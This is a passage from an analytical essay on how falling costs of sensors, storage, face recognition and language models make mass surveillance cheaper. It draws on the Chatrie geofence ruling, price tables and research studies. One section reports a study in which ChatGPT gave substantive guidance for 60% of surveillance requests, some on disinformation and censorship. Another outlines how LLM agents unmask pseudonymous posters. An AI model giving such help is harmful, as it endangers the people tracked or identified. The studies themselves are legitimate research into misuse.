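*Chatrie*, which the Court decided six to three on 29 June 2026, tested how far the idea extends. Google had worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement for answering geofence warrants. It first supplied unnamed data on every phone inside the fence, then the movements of phones the police picked, including outside the fence, and finally the names behind a shorter list. The magistrate in Chatrie's case approved all three steps together at the start. The warrant stated that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" but not how. In a concurring opinion, Justice Ketanji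 Brown Jackson pointed out that the officers first asked for further data on all 19 phones, and settled for nine only because Google insisted. For three of the nine, the records showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

The government argued that two hours of location data reveal too little about a person's life to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, answered that one visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defense lawyer can reveal a great deal, and that a geofence lets police choose those places. She added that constitutional protection against searches has never depended on the amount collected. In the case that brought wiretaps under the Fourth Amendment, police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. A time limit would also be easy to get around, since an officer could request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30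 to 6:30 p.m.

The government also invoked the third-party doctrine, since Chatrie had switched on Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. The Court replied that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service, but the prompt didn't tell them how often or how precisely Google would record their location. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires switching something on, so if doing that ended protection, little more than the phone itself would be covered. Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote on different grounds. He would drop the test of reasonable expectations and treat the records as Chatrie's own property, even though Google held them.

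Alito dissented. In his view, his argument in *Jones* protects people against long-term tracking, but here the police had looked at two hours of location records centered on a credit union, a public place, and Chatrie had chosen to create those records. He asked why phone location should have protection that bank records lack, since bank records can also show which clinics and political groups a person pays. He said that warrant requirements might soon extend to all digital surveillance. Justice Clarence Thomas joined him only in arguing that the Court should not have decided the case, partly because Google had since changed how it stores the data. Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not object to *Carpenter* or to hearing the case, but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records.

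Gorsuch voted with the majority but asked it the sharpest question. If an officer may follow a man for two hours without a warrant, why may the police not look up the same two hours on Google? One answer is cost. The police could easily have afforded a two-hour tail with five cars, which would have cost $550 at $275 an hour, but they had no suspect to follow. To get the same information by the old methods, they would have had to watch everyone near the credit union all the time in case somebody robbed it. Police never did this because it was far too expensive. But this argument doesn't support the whole ruling, which also covers two hours of records about a known suspect, whom the police could have afforded to tail.

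Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government. He argued that the police had probably not conducted a search, because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, though he too urged the Court not to rely on how short the period was. Slobogin's objection now looks stronger, because Kerr, who devised equilibrium adjustment, and the Court, which he says has adopted it, reached opposite conclusions in the most important tracking case in years.

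The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Chatrie compares the first step to a general warrant, the open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish. Jackson and Sotomayor think at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because the police chose whom to examine without going back to a judge. Kerr thinks a geofence warrant can be valid if it is narrow enough, and that this one was narrow enough at the first step, but he finds the second unclear. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. By October the court had set the case for argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded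 Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

The law on other kinds of tracking is also unsettled. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) raises the case of warrants that require Google to identify who searched for particular words. It is harder to predict how the Court would treat license plate readers. The Court distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper followed a car on public roads, where anyone could see it, and plate readers also record cars in plain view. But *Jones* also concerned public roads, and five justices still objected to four weeks of tracking. Under Bankston and Soltani's rule, the government would need a warrant to use any technology for mass location tracking.

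### What a warrant costs

A warrant restores almost none of the monetary cost that technology removed. If an agent spends four hours on the application, at a cost of $200, a month of phone tracking through Sprint costs $230 instead of $30. Tailing someone with five cars for the same month costs $184,800, so the warrant restores about a tenth of one percent of the lost cost. Warrants also did not keep geofence searches rare. The steep rise in requests to Google between 2018 and 2020 was a rise in warrants, so those officers were already meeting the requirement that *Chatrie* imposes. Froomkin similarly doubts how far judges limited wiretaps.

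To get a warrant, police must show probable cause, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and they cannot do that for everyone they are curious about. After *Jones*, the FBI had to get warrants for the roughly 3,000 GPS trackers it was using or switch them off. In many cases it went back to physical surveillance, with teams of six to eight agents, according to a news report that Bankston and Soltani cite. In those cases the law restored the cost that technology had removed. But the FBI could not have done this for every target. Even five agents per target, working around the clock, would have required 15,000 agents, and the Bureau had 13,785. With 50-hour weeks it would have needed about 50,000. It must have obtained warrants for many of the trackers or abandoned them. Bankston and Soltani don't report how many it abandoned, so their paper doesn't show how much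 tracking the ruling prevented.

The cost of mass tracking depends heavily on how many people one warrant can cover. The Midlothian warrant covered 19 phones, and a wider fence around a busier place could cover thousands for the same $200. If courts require probable cause for each person, the cost of lawful tracking will rise with the number of people tracked, as it did when agents had to follow them. Otherwise, adding another person to a warrant will cost almost nothing. The Supreme Court left this question to the Fourth Circuit, whose answer may affect the cost of mass tracking more than the Supreme Court's own ruling.

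Police also face few consequences for getting the law wrong the first time. The trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but still admitted the evidence, because the officers had relied on it in good faith. NC Criminal Law expects Chatrie's conviction to stand for the same reason, and Techdirt's *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) is unenthusiastic about the ruling. Officers will find it harder to claim good faith if they repeat a method after a court has condemned it. But the courts took seven years from the robbery to decide that this was a search, and by then Google could no longer carry one out. If each new technique stays in use until a defendant brings it before the justices, police will be free to use many of them cheaply for years.

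The largest gap in the rulings is that the Fourth Amendment restricts only governments, so companies may collect location data without asking a judge. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, which discloses in its privacy notice that its apps collect customers' precise location, and sets no specific limit there on how long it may keep the data. After *Chatrie*, police who demand those records will normally need a warrant, but tracking customers costs the company no more than before. The ruling also concerned data that police had compelled a company to produce, and it did not settle what happens when an agency buys the data from a broker. Judges applying the Fourth Amendment can do little about companies' own tracking, so any legal restriction on it would have to come from the lawmakers to whom Surden addressed his advice.

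## How far the cost of collecting and storing data has fallen

Bankston and Soltani's figures leave out the cost of equipment, but a city or company that wants to track everybody must first buy sensors and disks to store what they record. Sensors now cost a small fraction of what they did in the 1990s. Disks also got cheaper for decades, but by late 2026 their retail prices had more than doubled in two years.

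### Sensors

The 1990s prices below come from Brin, and the police GPS figure from Bankston and Soltani. The others are approximate list prices.

| Sensor | Earlier price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| Small video camera | $2,500, then $399 by the end of 1997 | about $20 (2017) |
| Camera drone | about $1 million (military, 1990s) | a few hundred dollars (consumer, 2020s) |
| Tracker for a car or bag | $240 for 28 days (police GPS device) | $29 (Apple AirTag, 2021) |
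| License plate reader | about $2,500 a year (around 2020) | about $3,000 a year (mid-2020s) |
| Landsat satellite image | about $600 (early 2000s) | free (since 2008) |

The pairs are only roughly comparable. The $20 Wyze camera streams video over a home internet connection, but it isn't disguised as a clock radio. A consumer drone flies for about half an hour, while a large military one can stay up all day. Landsat images are free, but each pixel covers a square 30 meters on a side, so they show forests and harbors but not cars. Still, cameras and drones have become so much cheaper that these differences in quality don't change the conclusion.

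The AirTag is cheap partly because it relies on phones that other people have paid for. It has no GPS receiver and needs no phone contract. It emits a Bluetooth signal, and any iPhone that passes by reports where it detected the signal. Apple sells the AirTag for finding keys and luggage, but it can also be used to track a former partner's car, so iPhones warn people when an unknown tag is moving with them.

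Goods are cheaper to track than people. A passive radio tag, which has no battery and draws its power from the reader that scans it, costs a few cents in bulk, so a shop can put one on every shirt. The reader has to be within a few meters, so it can record that a shirt went through a doorway but not where it went next. Parcels need only a printed barcode, which each depot scans. Since 2004, international rules have required large ships to broadcast their identity and position by radio to avoid collisions, and anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the signal.

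License plate readers are the only item in the table whose price has risen. Flock leases its cameras for an annual fee that also covers the mobile connection, the database and repairs. The $3,000 fee is still low compared with the old methods, since five agents in five cars cost that much in about 11 hours. If a reader recorded a hypothetical 5,000 cars a day, it would make about 1.8 million records a year at less than a fifth of a cent each.

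### The price of a terabyte

According to *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026), the cost of hard disk storage fell by roughly 87% between 2009 and 2022. That is a fall of about 14% a year, which halves the cost about every four and a half years.

In *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, Kretzschmar (2026) extended the series with his own receipts. He runs a home server and buys external drives, mostly around Black Friday.

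| Date | Price per terabyte |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | $18.00 |
| October 2020 | $14.58 |
| November 2021 | $14.29 |
| August 2022 | $17.14 |
| October 2023 | $11.11 |
| November 2024 | $12.50 |
| May 2025 | $14.00 |
| November 2026 (listing) | $27.50 |

The last two November prices are for the same 20-terabyte drive at the same store. If the price had kept falling by 14% a year from 2018, a terabyte would now cost about $5. One man's receipts are weak evidence about the world market, but other sources also report higher prices. ITdaily's *SSD and HDD prices are skyrocketing* cites a German survey that found European disk prices up 46% on average in four months. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* describes a price index in which a 30-terabyte business drive rose from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026, or from $16.50 to about $40.50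 per terabyte. The index comes from VDURA, which sells storage systems and has already revised its past figures once, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

The price of flash storage, which has no moving parts, rose faster. The same index puts a 30-terabyte flash drive at $22,600, up from $3,460 a year earlier. Memory chip prices rose too. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says memory price hikes are the new normal* reports a forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, which would be the steepest quarterly rise on record.

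Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, attributes the doubling of both flash and disk prices to demand from AI data centers, which is the usual explanation. ITdaily found the link less clear for disks and guessed that companies priced out of flash were buying disks instead, which would make AI an indirect cause. Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, adds a cause unrelated to AI. High-capacity drives contain helium, Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, and Iranian missiles struck Qatar's main gas complex in March 2026.

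Large buyers have faced much smaller price rises than Kretzschmar. *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the industry's average price per gigabyte was only 14% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. Even that increase ended years of falling prices.

Revenue per terabyte has since risen at Seagate, one of the three remaining hard disk makers. ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка Seagate в ЦОД-сегменте подскочила на 63 %* (2026), a Russian report on the quarter that ended on 2 October, gives revenue of $4.2 billion on 220 exabytes shipped. An exabyte is a million terabytes, so the average was about $19 per terabyte, up from about $14 the year before. Data center customers alone paid about $17, up from about $15 in the previous quarter, based on the figures in Mellor's *Seagate HAMRing customers* (2026).

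The cost of making a terabyte has still kept falling. *希捷科技发布2027财年第一财季财务业绩* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same results, reports that Seagate's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 39.4% to 57.3% in a year. Seagate's production cost per terabyte therefore fell 6%, from about $8.75 to $8.20, while the price rose by a third. *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of the company's call with investors, reports that the yearly fall in production cost has slowed from about 15% to mid single digits because parts bought from suppliers have become more expensive.

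AI demand has thus stopped disk prices from falling, but it has only slowed the fall in the cost of making disks. Prices could come down quickly if manufacturers competed for customers again, though that probably won't happen soon. Seagate has promised most of its data center output through 2028 and plans to increase the capacity of its drives rather than build more of them. Huxiu's article gives an industry shortfall of about 300 exabytes for 2026 and forecasts no large increase in supply before 2028. The first step in the pessimists' argument is that costs fall, which was true for disk buyers for decades but is false at the moment.

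### What it costs to keep everyone's movements

Suppose that a company records the location of 340 million phones, about one for each person in the United States, every two minutes, which is how often Google's Location History did it. That makes 720 points a day for each phone. A point needs about 20 bytes: eight to identify the phone, four for the time, and eight for latitude and longitude. The total is

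340,000,000 × 720 × 20 × 365 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or about 1,800 terabytes a year. At $19 each, the disks cost about $34,000. That is a hundredth of a cent per person.

Video takes up much more space. A camera that records two megabits a second, enough for a usable picture, fills 7.9 terabytes in a year. The disks to hold that cost $150, or $15 billion for 100 million cameras.

The table repeats both examples at VDURA's price of $40.50 and adds some objects. The record sizes for cars, parcels and ships are rough guesses. The figures for Flock's 20 billion scans a month are based on 100 bytes per scan as text, or 100 kilobytes with a photograph.

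| One year of records | Data | Disks at $19 per terabyte | Disks at $40.50 per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million phones | 1,800 terabytes | $34,000 | $72,000 |
| Flock's vehicle scans, text only | 24 terabytes | $460 | $970 |
| Flock's vehicle scans with photographs | 24,000 terabytes | $460,000 | $970,000 |
| A billion parcels, ten scans each | 1 terabyte | $19 | $41 |
| 100,000 ships, located every two minutes | 0.5 terabytes | $10 | $21 |
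| One video camera | 7.9 terabytes | $150 | $320 |
| 100 million video cameras | 790 million terabytes | $15 billion | $32 billion |

These costs cover only bare disks holding one copy. A real system keeps two or three copies and needs servers to hold the disks, so it might cost several times more. The difference hardly matters for phones, cars, parcels and ships. Even at ten times the higher price, storing a year of the whole country's movements would cost $720,000, less than Bankston and Soltani's estimate for following four suspects for a month with five cars each.

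The shortage makes the $15 billion figure for video unrealistic. The 100 million cameras would fill 790 exabytes a year, about what Seagate ships to all its customers in eleven months. Nobody could buy that much at today's price when the makers have already sold their output.

Camera owners therefore save money by deleting recordings. If each recording is erased after 30 days, a camera needs only 0.65 terabytes, or $12 worth of reusable disk space. The shortage gives owners a reason to keep recordings only briefly. Faced with this year's prices, Kretzschmar was considering running five disks instead of ten, and a town with a few hundred cameras might make the same choice. High prices could protect people's privacy for a while, as the expense of following them once did. This protection would also be accidental, and it would end when disks became cheap again.

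The burden of higher drive prices would also fall unevenly. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage* reports that the Internet Archive, Wikimedia, academics and hobby archivists are struggling to find drives or paying extremely high prices for them. Companies with long contracts can still get drives. The shortage is a greater obstacle to a citizens' group that wants to keep footage of the police than to the data brokers and cloud companies that hold most records about people.

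### Data that nobody set out to collect

Some of the cheapest tracking data requires no new sensors. The risk specialist Dan Geer once asked an audience of security experts what would happen if surveillance became "too cheap to meter", as nuclear electricity was once promised to be. In *Surveillance Too Cheap to Meter*, the Danish programmer Poul-Henning Kamp argues that surveillance of mobile phones has already reached that point.

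A network can put a call through only if it knows which base station the phone is near, so it produces a location record as a by-product. As companies added base stations to carry more traffic, these locations became more exact, from tens of kilometers in the 1960s to tens of meters. Companies could delete the record as soon as the phone moves on, but Kamp explains why they keep it. They once needed call records to prove long-distance bills in court, and they kept the habit after those bills disappeared. The data also helps engineers find faults for the first few days, and it is interesting. Above all, it is cheap, because "it pours out of the system whether you want it to or not".

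To stop the surveillance, a phone company would have to get its suppliers to change their equipment, alter its own office systems, and rewrite customer contracts so that it no longer relied on the records in a dispute. Kamp concludes that stopping would cost phone companies more than continuing.

His remark that "disk space costs nothing" is still closer to true than one might expect after the price rises of 2026. A network that records each of its ten million customers every two minutes needs about 53 terabytes of storage a year. That much disk costs $1,000 at Seagate's average price and about $2,100 at VDURA's.

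The comparison between stopping and continuing is less solid. Most of the costs Kamp lists are one-time, and the work is much cheaper if a company does it while replacing equipment, as networks do with each new generation of mobile technology. He also says that lawmakers have generally made collection a condition of a mobile license. Where that is so, companies keep the records partly because the state requires it, and the state could drop the requirement at almost no cost to itself. Google's decision to move Location History onto users' phones shows that a company can give up a central store of data when it has reason to, though Google still has plenty of other data about the same people.

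Kamp's remedy is "a stiff tax on surveillance data". Judging by storage costs alone, the tax could be small, because $1 a year for each person tracked would be 10,000 times the cost of the disks for that person's location data. But its effect would depend on what the records earn, because a company that sells a person's movements for $5 a year would pay the dollar and keep tracking.

Data on the movements of objects is also often a by-product. Ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions, couriers scan parcels so that they can find lost ones, and toll operators record cars in order to charge their drivers. Someone who later wants to know where a cargo or a car has been pays only for a copy of the data. Surveillance has to cover the full cost of purpose-built systems such as plate readers, which is one reason a town can realistically vote to remove them. A vote to end ship broadcasts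 is much less likely, because ships need them to avoid collisions.

### Archiving encrypted traffic

Internet traffic is a good test of cheap storage because there is so much of it and most of it is encrypted. An intelligence agency that records encrypted messages today can't read them, but it might be able to later if someone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break the method the two ends used to agree on a key. Experts surveyed expect that to happen sometime between 2030 and 2040. Blanco-Romero and colleagues calculated the cost of keeping the recordings until then.

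They start from an estimate that people's internet use amounts to 8,800 exabytes a year. Encrypted data looks like random noise, so the agency can't compress it, and it has to store every byte. They then apply the price of the cheapest cloud archives, about $12 per terabyte per year with buildings and power included. Keeping one year's traffic for a year costs:

| Share of world traffic | Data a year | Cost |
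|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 exabytes | $1.1 billion |
| 10% | 880 exabytes | $11 billion |
| 100% | 8,800 exabytes | $107 billion |

Magnetic tape is even cheaper, at $5.25 per terabyte for the tape alone. The agency buys it once, and it lasts for decades. Tape prices had not risen along with disk and flash prices. Because recordings accumulate each year, the total cost for 1% of traffic over ten years is between $10 billion and $100 billion.

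Blanco-Romero and colleagues call storage economically trivial for a state. They are right about storing 1% of traffic, since the United States spends around $100 billion a year on intelligence. Storing 100% is more a calculation than a plan, because it would take 8,800 exabytes, ten times what Seagate now ships in a year. Their forecast also allows for storage prices rising by at most 10% a year, but disk prices have already risen more than that in 2026. If cloud prices followed and tripled, storing 1% of traffic would cost $3.3 billion, which the largest agencies could still afford but most countries could not.

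The figures leave out the cost of tapping the traffic, which the paper calls a separate and substantial investment. An agency has to reach the cables itself or compel the companies that run them to provide access. Russia compels its internet providers by law, which shifts the expense to them.

The agency must also know which 1% to keep. It can often read the name of the website a person is visiting, even though the rest of the traffic is encrypted. A newer protocol, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name too when many sites share the same servers. The agency then has to guess what to keep from the size and timing of the traffic, or store far more of it, and storing everything would cost a hundred times as much as storing 1%. Some of what it stores may remain unreadable even with a quantum computer. By late 2025, more than half of the traffic from human users on Cloudflare, a company that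 carries a large share of the web, used key agreement designed to withstand quantum computers.

### Costs that have not fallen

Street cameras still need people to install and repair them, and that labor can cost more than the equipment. In an example with invented but plausible costs, a town buys a camera for $100 and pays two workers $50 an hour each for half a day to install it, or $400 in all. Each year it also pays $100 for a repair visit and $13 for electricity. Disks that hold 30 days of video cost $12. The first-year total is $625, including $500 for labor. If the camera and disks were free, the town would still pay $513.

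Wages tend to rise, so further progress in electronics will make such a system only slightly cheaper, and this year's disk prices make it only slightly more expensive. The same probably explains why plate readers have not fallen in price as cameras have, since most of what the town pays for is service.

Tracking people through their phones avoids nearly all the cost of installing and maintaining equipment, such as putting up poles and changing batteries. The people being tracked buy the phones, charge them every night, carry them around and replace them when they break.

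The largest remaining cost of cameras is paying people to watch the screens. Brin reported that King's Lynn recovered the price of its cameras within a few months from savings on patrols. Those savings shrink if the town has to hire people to watch, and cameras that nobody watches seem to do little against crime. If an operator earns $25 an hour and can follow 50 cameras at once, which is a generous assumption, round-the-clock watching costs $4,380 a year for each camera, 29 times as much as the disks needed to keep everything it records.

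## How far the cost of analyzing the data has fallen

A recording is useless until someone looks at it, and watching a video takes about as long as recording it. The 100 million cameras in the storage example would record 876 billion hours a year. Even if each operator followed 50 screens at once, watching everything live would take nearly nine million full-time operators. Camera owners therefore left most footage unwatched until a crime gave them a reason to look. As with wiretaps, the need for human labor protected people as long as computers could store pictures and speech but not interpret them.

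Software can now do most of the watching and listening. Following up on a match is still expensive, because someone has to check it, identify the person and decide what to do.

### Turning recordings into something searchable

Automated analysis began with license plates, because a plate carries a few characters in a standard typeface. British government engineers had working plate readers by about 1980. Once a computer has turned a photo of a plate into text, finding a car is as easy as finding a word in a document.

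Face recognition software turns each photo of a face into a list of numbers called a faceprint. Developers train it so that two photos of the same person produce similar faceprints. The software scores how similar two faceprints are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold that the system's owner chooses. Accuracy rose sharply after 2014, when developers adopted deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples which features matter. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the scientist who runs the US government's face recognition tests, gives the example of two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two leading programs from 2014 failed to match them, while programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them with a high score.

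A similar method lets people search video by typing a description. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with captions. It converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture of a man with a red backpack gets a list close to the one for the words "man with a red backpack". A search program computes a list for each frame in advance, then returns the frames whose lists are closest to the one for the user's description. Flock's version, FreeForm, lets police search for a car by its appearance when they don't have its plate number. These searches return the nearest matches, however poor, so even a search for something that never happened returns frames.

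These lists take up much less space than video. If each list has 512 numbers of four bytes, storing one per second takes about 65 gigabytes per camera a year, less than 1% of the 7.9 terabytes that the video fills. The disk space for the lists costs little more than a dollar. A town that erases its video after 30 days to save money could keep the lists for years and still find out when a red backpack went by.

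### How accurate face recognition has become

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the face recognition tests that most vendors cite. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photos the companies have never seen, in some tests searching for one face among 12 million. The software can miss a person who is in the database, or raise a false alarm by matching someone who isn't. NIST explains that changing a program's match threshold to reduce one of these errors increases the other.

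In 2018 NIST reported that at least 28 developers had face recognition programs that outperformed the best one from late 2013. With good portraits, the best programs missed the right person in fewer than 0.2% of searches. For at least 10% of images, the person had aged or the picture was poor, and a human had to decide whether the match was real. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people while raising a false alarm in one search in 1,000. NEC's miss rate is harder to achieve than the similar 2018 rate because it counts only matches that score high enough to keep false alarms rare.

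Companies are still making face recognition more accurate. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it had ranked first in NIST's test of searches through 12 million police photos and had cut its errors in matching visa photos to border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement doesn't give the error rates, and if they were already tiny, a 40% cut would prevent few errors.

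Grother now expects a search to succeed every time if the software is recent and good, the person is in the database, and the photos are recent, genuine and reasonably clear. He put his own 2004 portrait among 12 million others and searched for it with earlier and later photos of himself. The software ranked him first with a high score even when the search photo showed him in full profile, though a few photos gave weak results or none. Children are harder to match as they grow up, and Clearview AI's 2024 software missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when ten years had passed since a photo taken in their early teens.

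Surveillance cameras rarely get a clear image of a face because people walk past without looking up. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best software of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage.

| Footage | People in the database | Missed in 2015 | Missed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
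| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Television news | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The concourse result is the most relevant to tracking people in public. The software missed one person in 20 at a threshold NIST set to allow ten false alarms in 48 hours of footage. Only 50 actors walked through that concourse, so that miss rate is a rough figure. Distance still protects people somewhat. With long lenses and cooperative subjects, the software could recognize faces at 300 meters, but accuracy dropped sharply at 650 meters and beyond.

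Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. ROC, a vendor in Denver, advertises that it can search 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. At that speed, 17 such machines could check a million faces a day against all 12 million.

### The price of a machine that reads and watches

Face recognition only checks whether two faces match, while language models can answer almost any question about a text. Companies charge for using language models by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. An hour of conversation is about 12,000 tokens. The prices below are approximate list prices at release for text given to the model; text it generates costs more.

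| Model | Release | Price per million tokens read | Reading an hour of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | 36 cents |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | 2 cents |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | $0.20 | a quarter of a cent |

Grok 4.1 Fast was a better model than GPT-4 and cost 150 times less. The strongest models don't always get cheaper. GPT-5.2 cost 40% more than GPT-5 had four months earlier. But having a model read a transcript now costs less than producing the transcript. At OpenAI's 2025 transcription rate of about 36 cents an hour, transcribing an hour-long call and summarizing it with GPT-5.2 would cost roughly 39 cents. Paying an FBI agent to listen to the same call costs $50. At these prices an agency can afford the bulk eavesdropping that Schneier predicted.

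Video costs more. In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that reads pictures as well as text, and counted each frame as 258 tokens. If it looks at one frame a second all year, the calculation for one camera is

258 × 86,400 × 365 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 ≈ $814.

That is less than a fifth of the $4,380 that a human operator cost per camera, but more than five times the cost of the disks. For 100 million cameras, it would cost $81 billion a year. Analyzing one frame every ten seconds would cut this to about $8 billion, but could miss brief events such as a pickpocket's theft. A cheap program, such as one that detects movement, can save more by choosing which frames the model processes.

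### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Many people write online under invented names, and until recently they were fairly safe from being identified unless someone was willing to spend hours on it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether language models could do this work instead. A model summarizes what a person's posts reveal about them, searches for people who fit, and checks the most likely candidates.

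To test identification on accounts whose owners were known, researchers collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave each profile to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to guess in the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. An investigator paid $50 an hour who needed four hours would cost $200.

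A larger experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When the system was tuned so that 99% of its guesses were right, it found 45% of the owners. An older statistical method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. With 90% of guesses right, the system's success declined slowly as the pool grew, from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 45% among a million, though that extends a trend line well past their data.

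The researchers acknowledge that these rates probably overstate the danger to a careful person, because people who link their accounts to LinkedIn are not trying to hide. People who write more are also much easier to identify. When the researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two profiles and tried to match them again, they succeeded for 3% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. The test closest to real anonymity used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. Based on the researchers' manual checks, the agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research.

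The price of these searches matters more for irreversibility than their exact success rate. Lermen and colleagues note that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, at much lower cost. They doubt that AI companies can block such searches, because each step resembles ordinary summarizing or ranking. They think websites could make it harder to copy users' posts in bulk. That would protect future posts better than old ones, since many people already have copies of Reddit's archives.

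### Advice on building a system

Language models can also replace some of the experts who design surveillance systems, which lowers the fixed cost. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested this on ChatGPT's free public website between March and May 2026. The study submitted 55 plain-language surveillance requests, each in a new session, and a human reviewer judged the answers. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33, or 60%. It complied with six of the seven requests to plan infrastructure, such as a network of plate readers for a whole metropolitan area, but with only four of the 11 about disinformation and censorship.

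The 60% applies only to these 55 requests and isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, as Hussain stresses. One person did the main scoring, though two other language models agreed with the scores at least 84% of the time. Many of the requests also have lawful uses. A city that wants a plate reader network can already pay Flock to design and install one. Hussain concedes that much of the guidance probably exists in manuals and forums, but argues that ChatGPT is more convenient because it gathers the guidance in one place and answers follow-up questions. The study didn't compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, so it doesn't show how much effort this saves. ChatGPT probably saves the most effort for small watchers, such as a suspicious employer or a stalker, who have no vendor to call.

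### Software that chooses the suspects

License plate readers were originally used to find cars that police were already looking for, but the U.S. Border Patrol uses its network of readers to decide which cars to look for. Tau and Burke (2025) revealed in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, that the agency monitors millions of drivers across the country. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents or local police may then stop the driver, and some stops have led to searches and arrests.

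Agents could not have done this by hand at any realistic cost, because it means comparing every trip with every other trip to find the odd ones. The program has since drawn objections and appears to be growing. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reported that Senator Edward Markey compared it to surveillance in China and demanded details. In March 2026 The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026) described new plate readers in Southern California that seem to belong to the agency. In September 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units also analyze Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police, who pull over people not suspected of any specific crime.

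Local police do something similar with their own cameras. TechSpot's *Police are pulling people over* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union has outlined a pattern of traffic stops based solely on data from Flock and other license plate readers.

The public can't judge how well the software works without knowing how many drivers it flags and how many of those drivers are smugglers. Arrests alone don't show that it works, since police who stop enough cars will find contraband in some of them.

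### A thousand false alerts

If a city's cameras compared a million faces a day with a watchlist, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the level at which NEC achieved its 0.15%, would produce 1,000 false alerts a day. If an officer needed ten minutes to check each one, the checks would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Hours of review | Cost at $50 an hour |
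|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 167 | $8,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17 | $830 |

Suppose that 20 people on the watchlist walk past that day and the software spots 19 of them. At the higher false-alarm rate, only 19 of 1,019 alerts are correct, or about 2%. At the lower rate, 19 of 119 are correct, or about 16%, assuming the stricter threshold doesn't make the software miss more people. Officers who find that 98% of alerts are wrong may stop checking them carefully.

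The number of false matches to review depends as much on the length of the watchlist as on the accuracy of the software. If the software mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons, a passer-by has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly matching someone on a list of 1,000 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance with a list of 100. Cutting the list from 1,000 names to 100 therefore reduces review as much as cutting the software's error rate tenfold. With a list of 12 million people, keeping the chance of a false match at 1 in 1,000 would require software that confuses two strangers only about once in 12 billion comparisons.

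False alarms are also more common for some groups than for others. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it can't adjust the threshold to each person in the picture. One program in Grother's talk, with its threshold set for a nominal false match rate of 1 in 500, returned a false match in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the database, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. For the same number of searches, a city using this program would mistakenly send officers after East Asian women about 80 times as often as Eastern European men.

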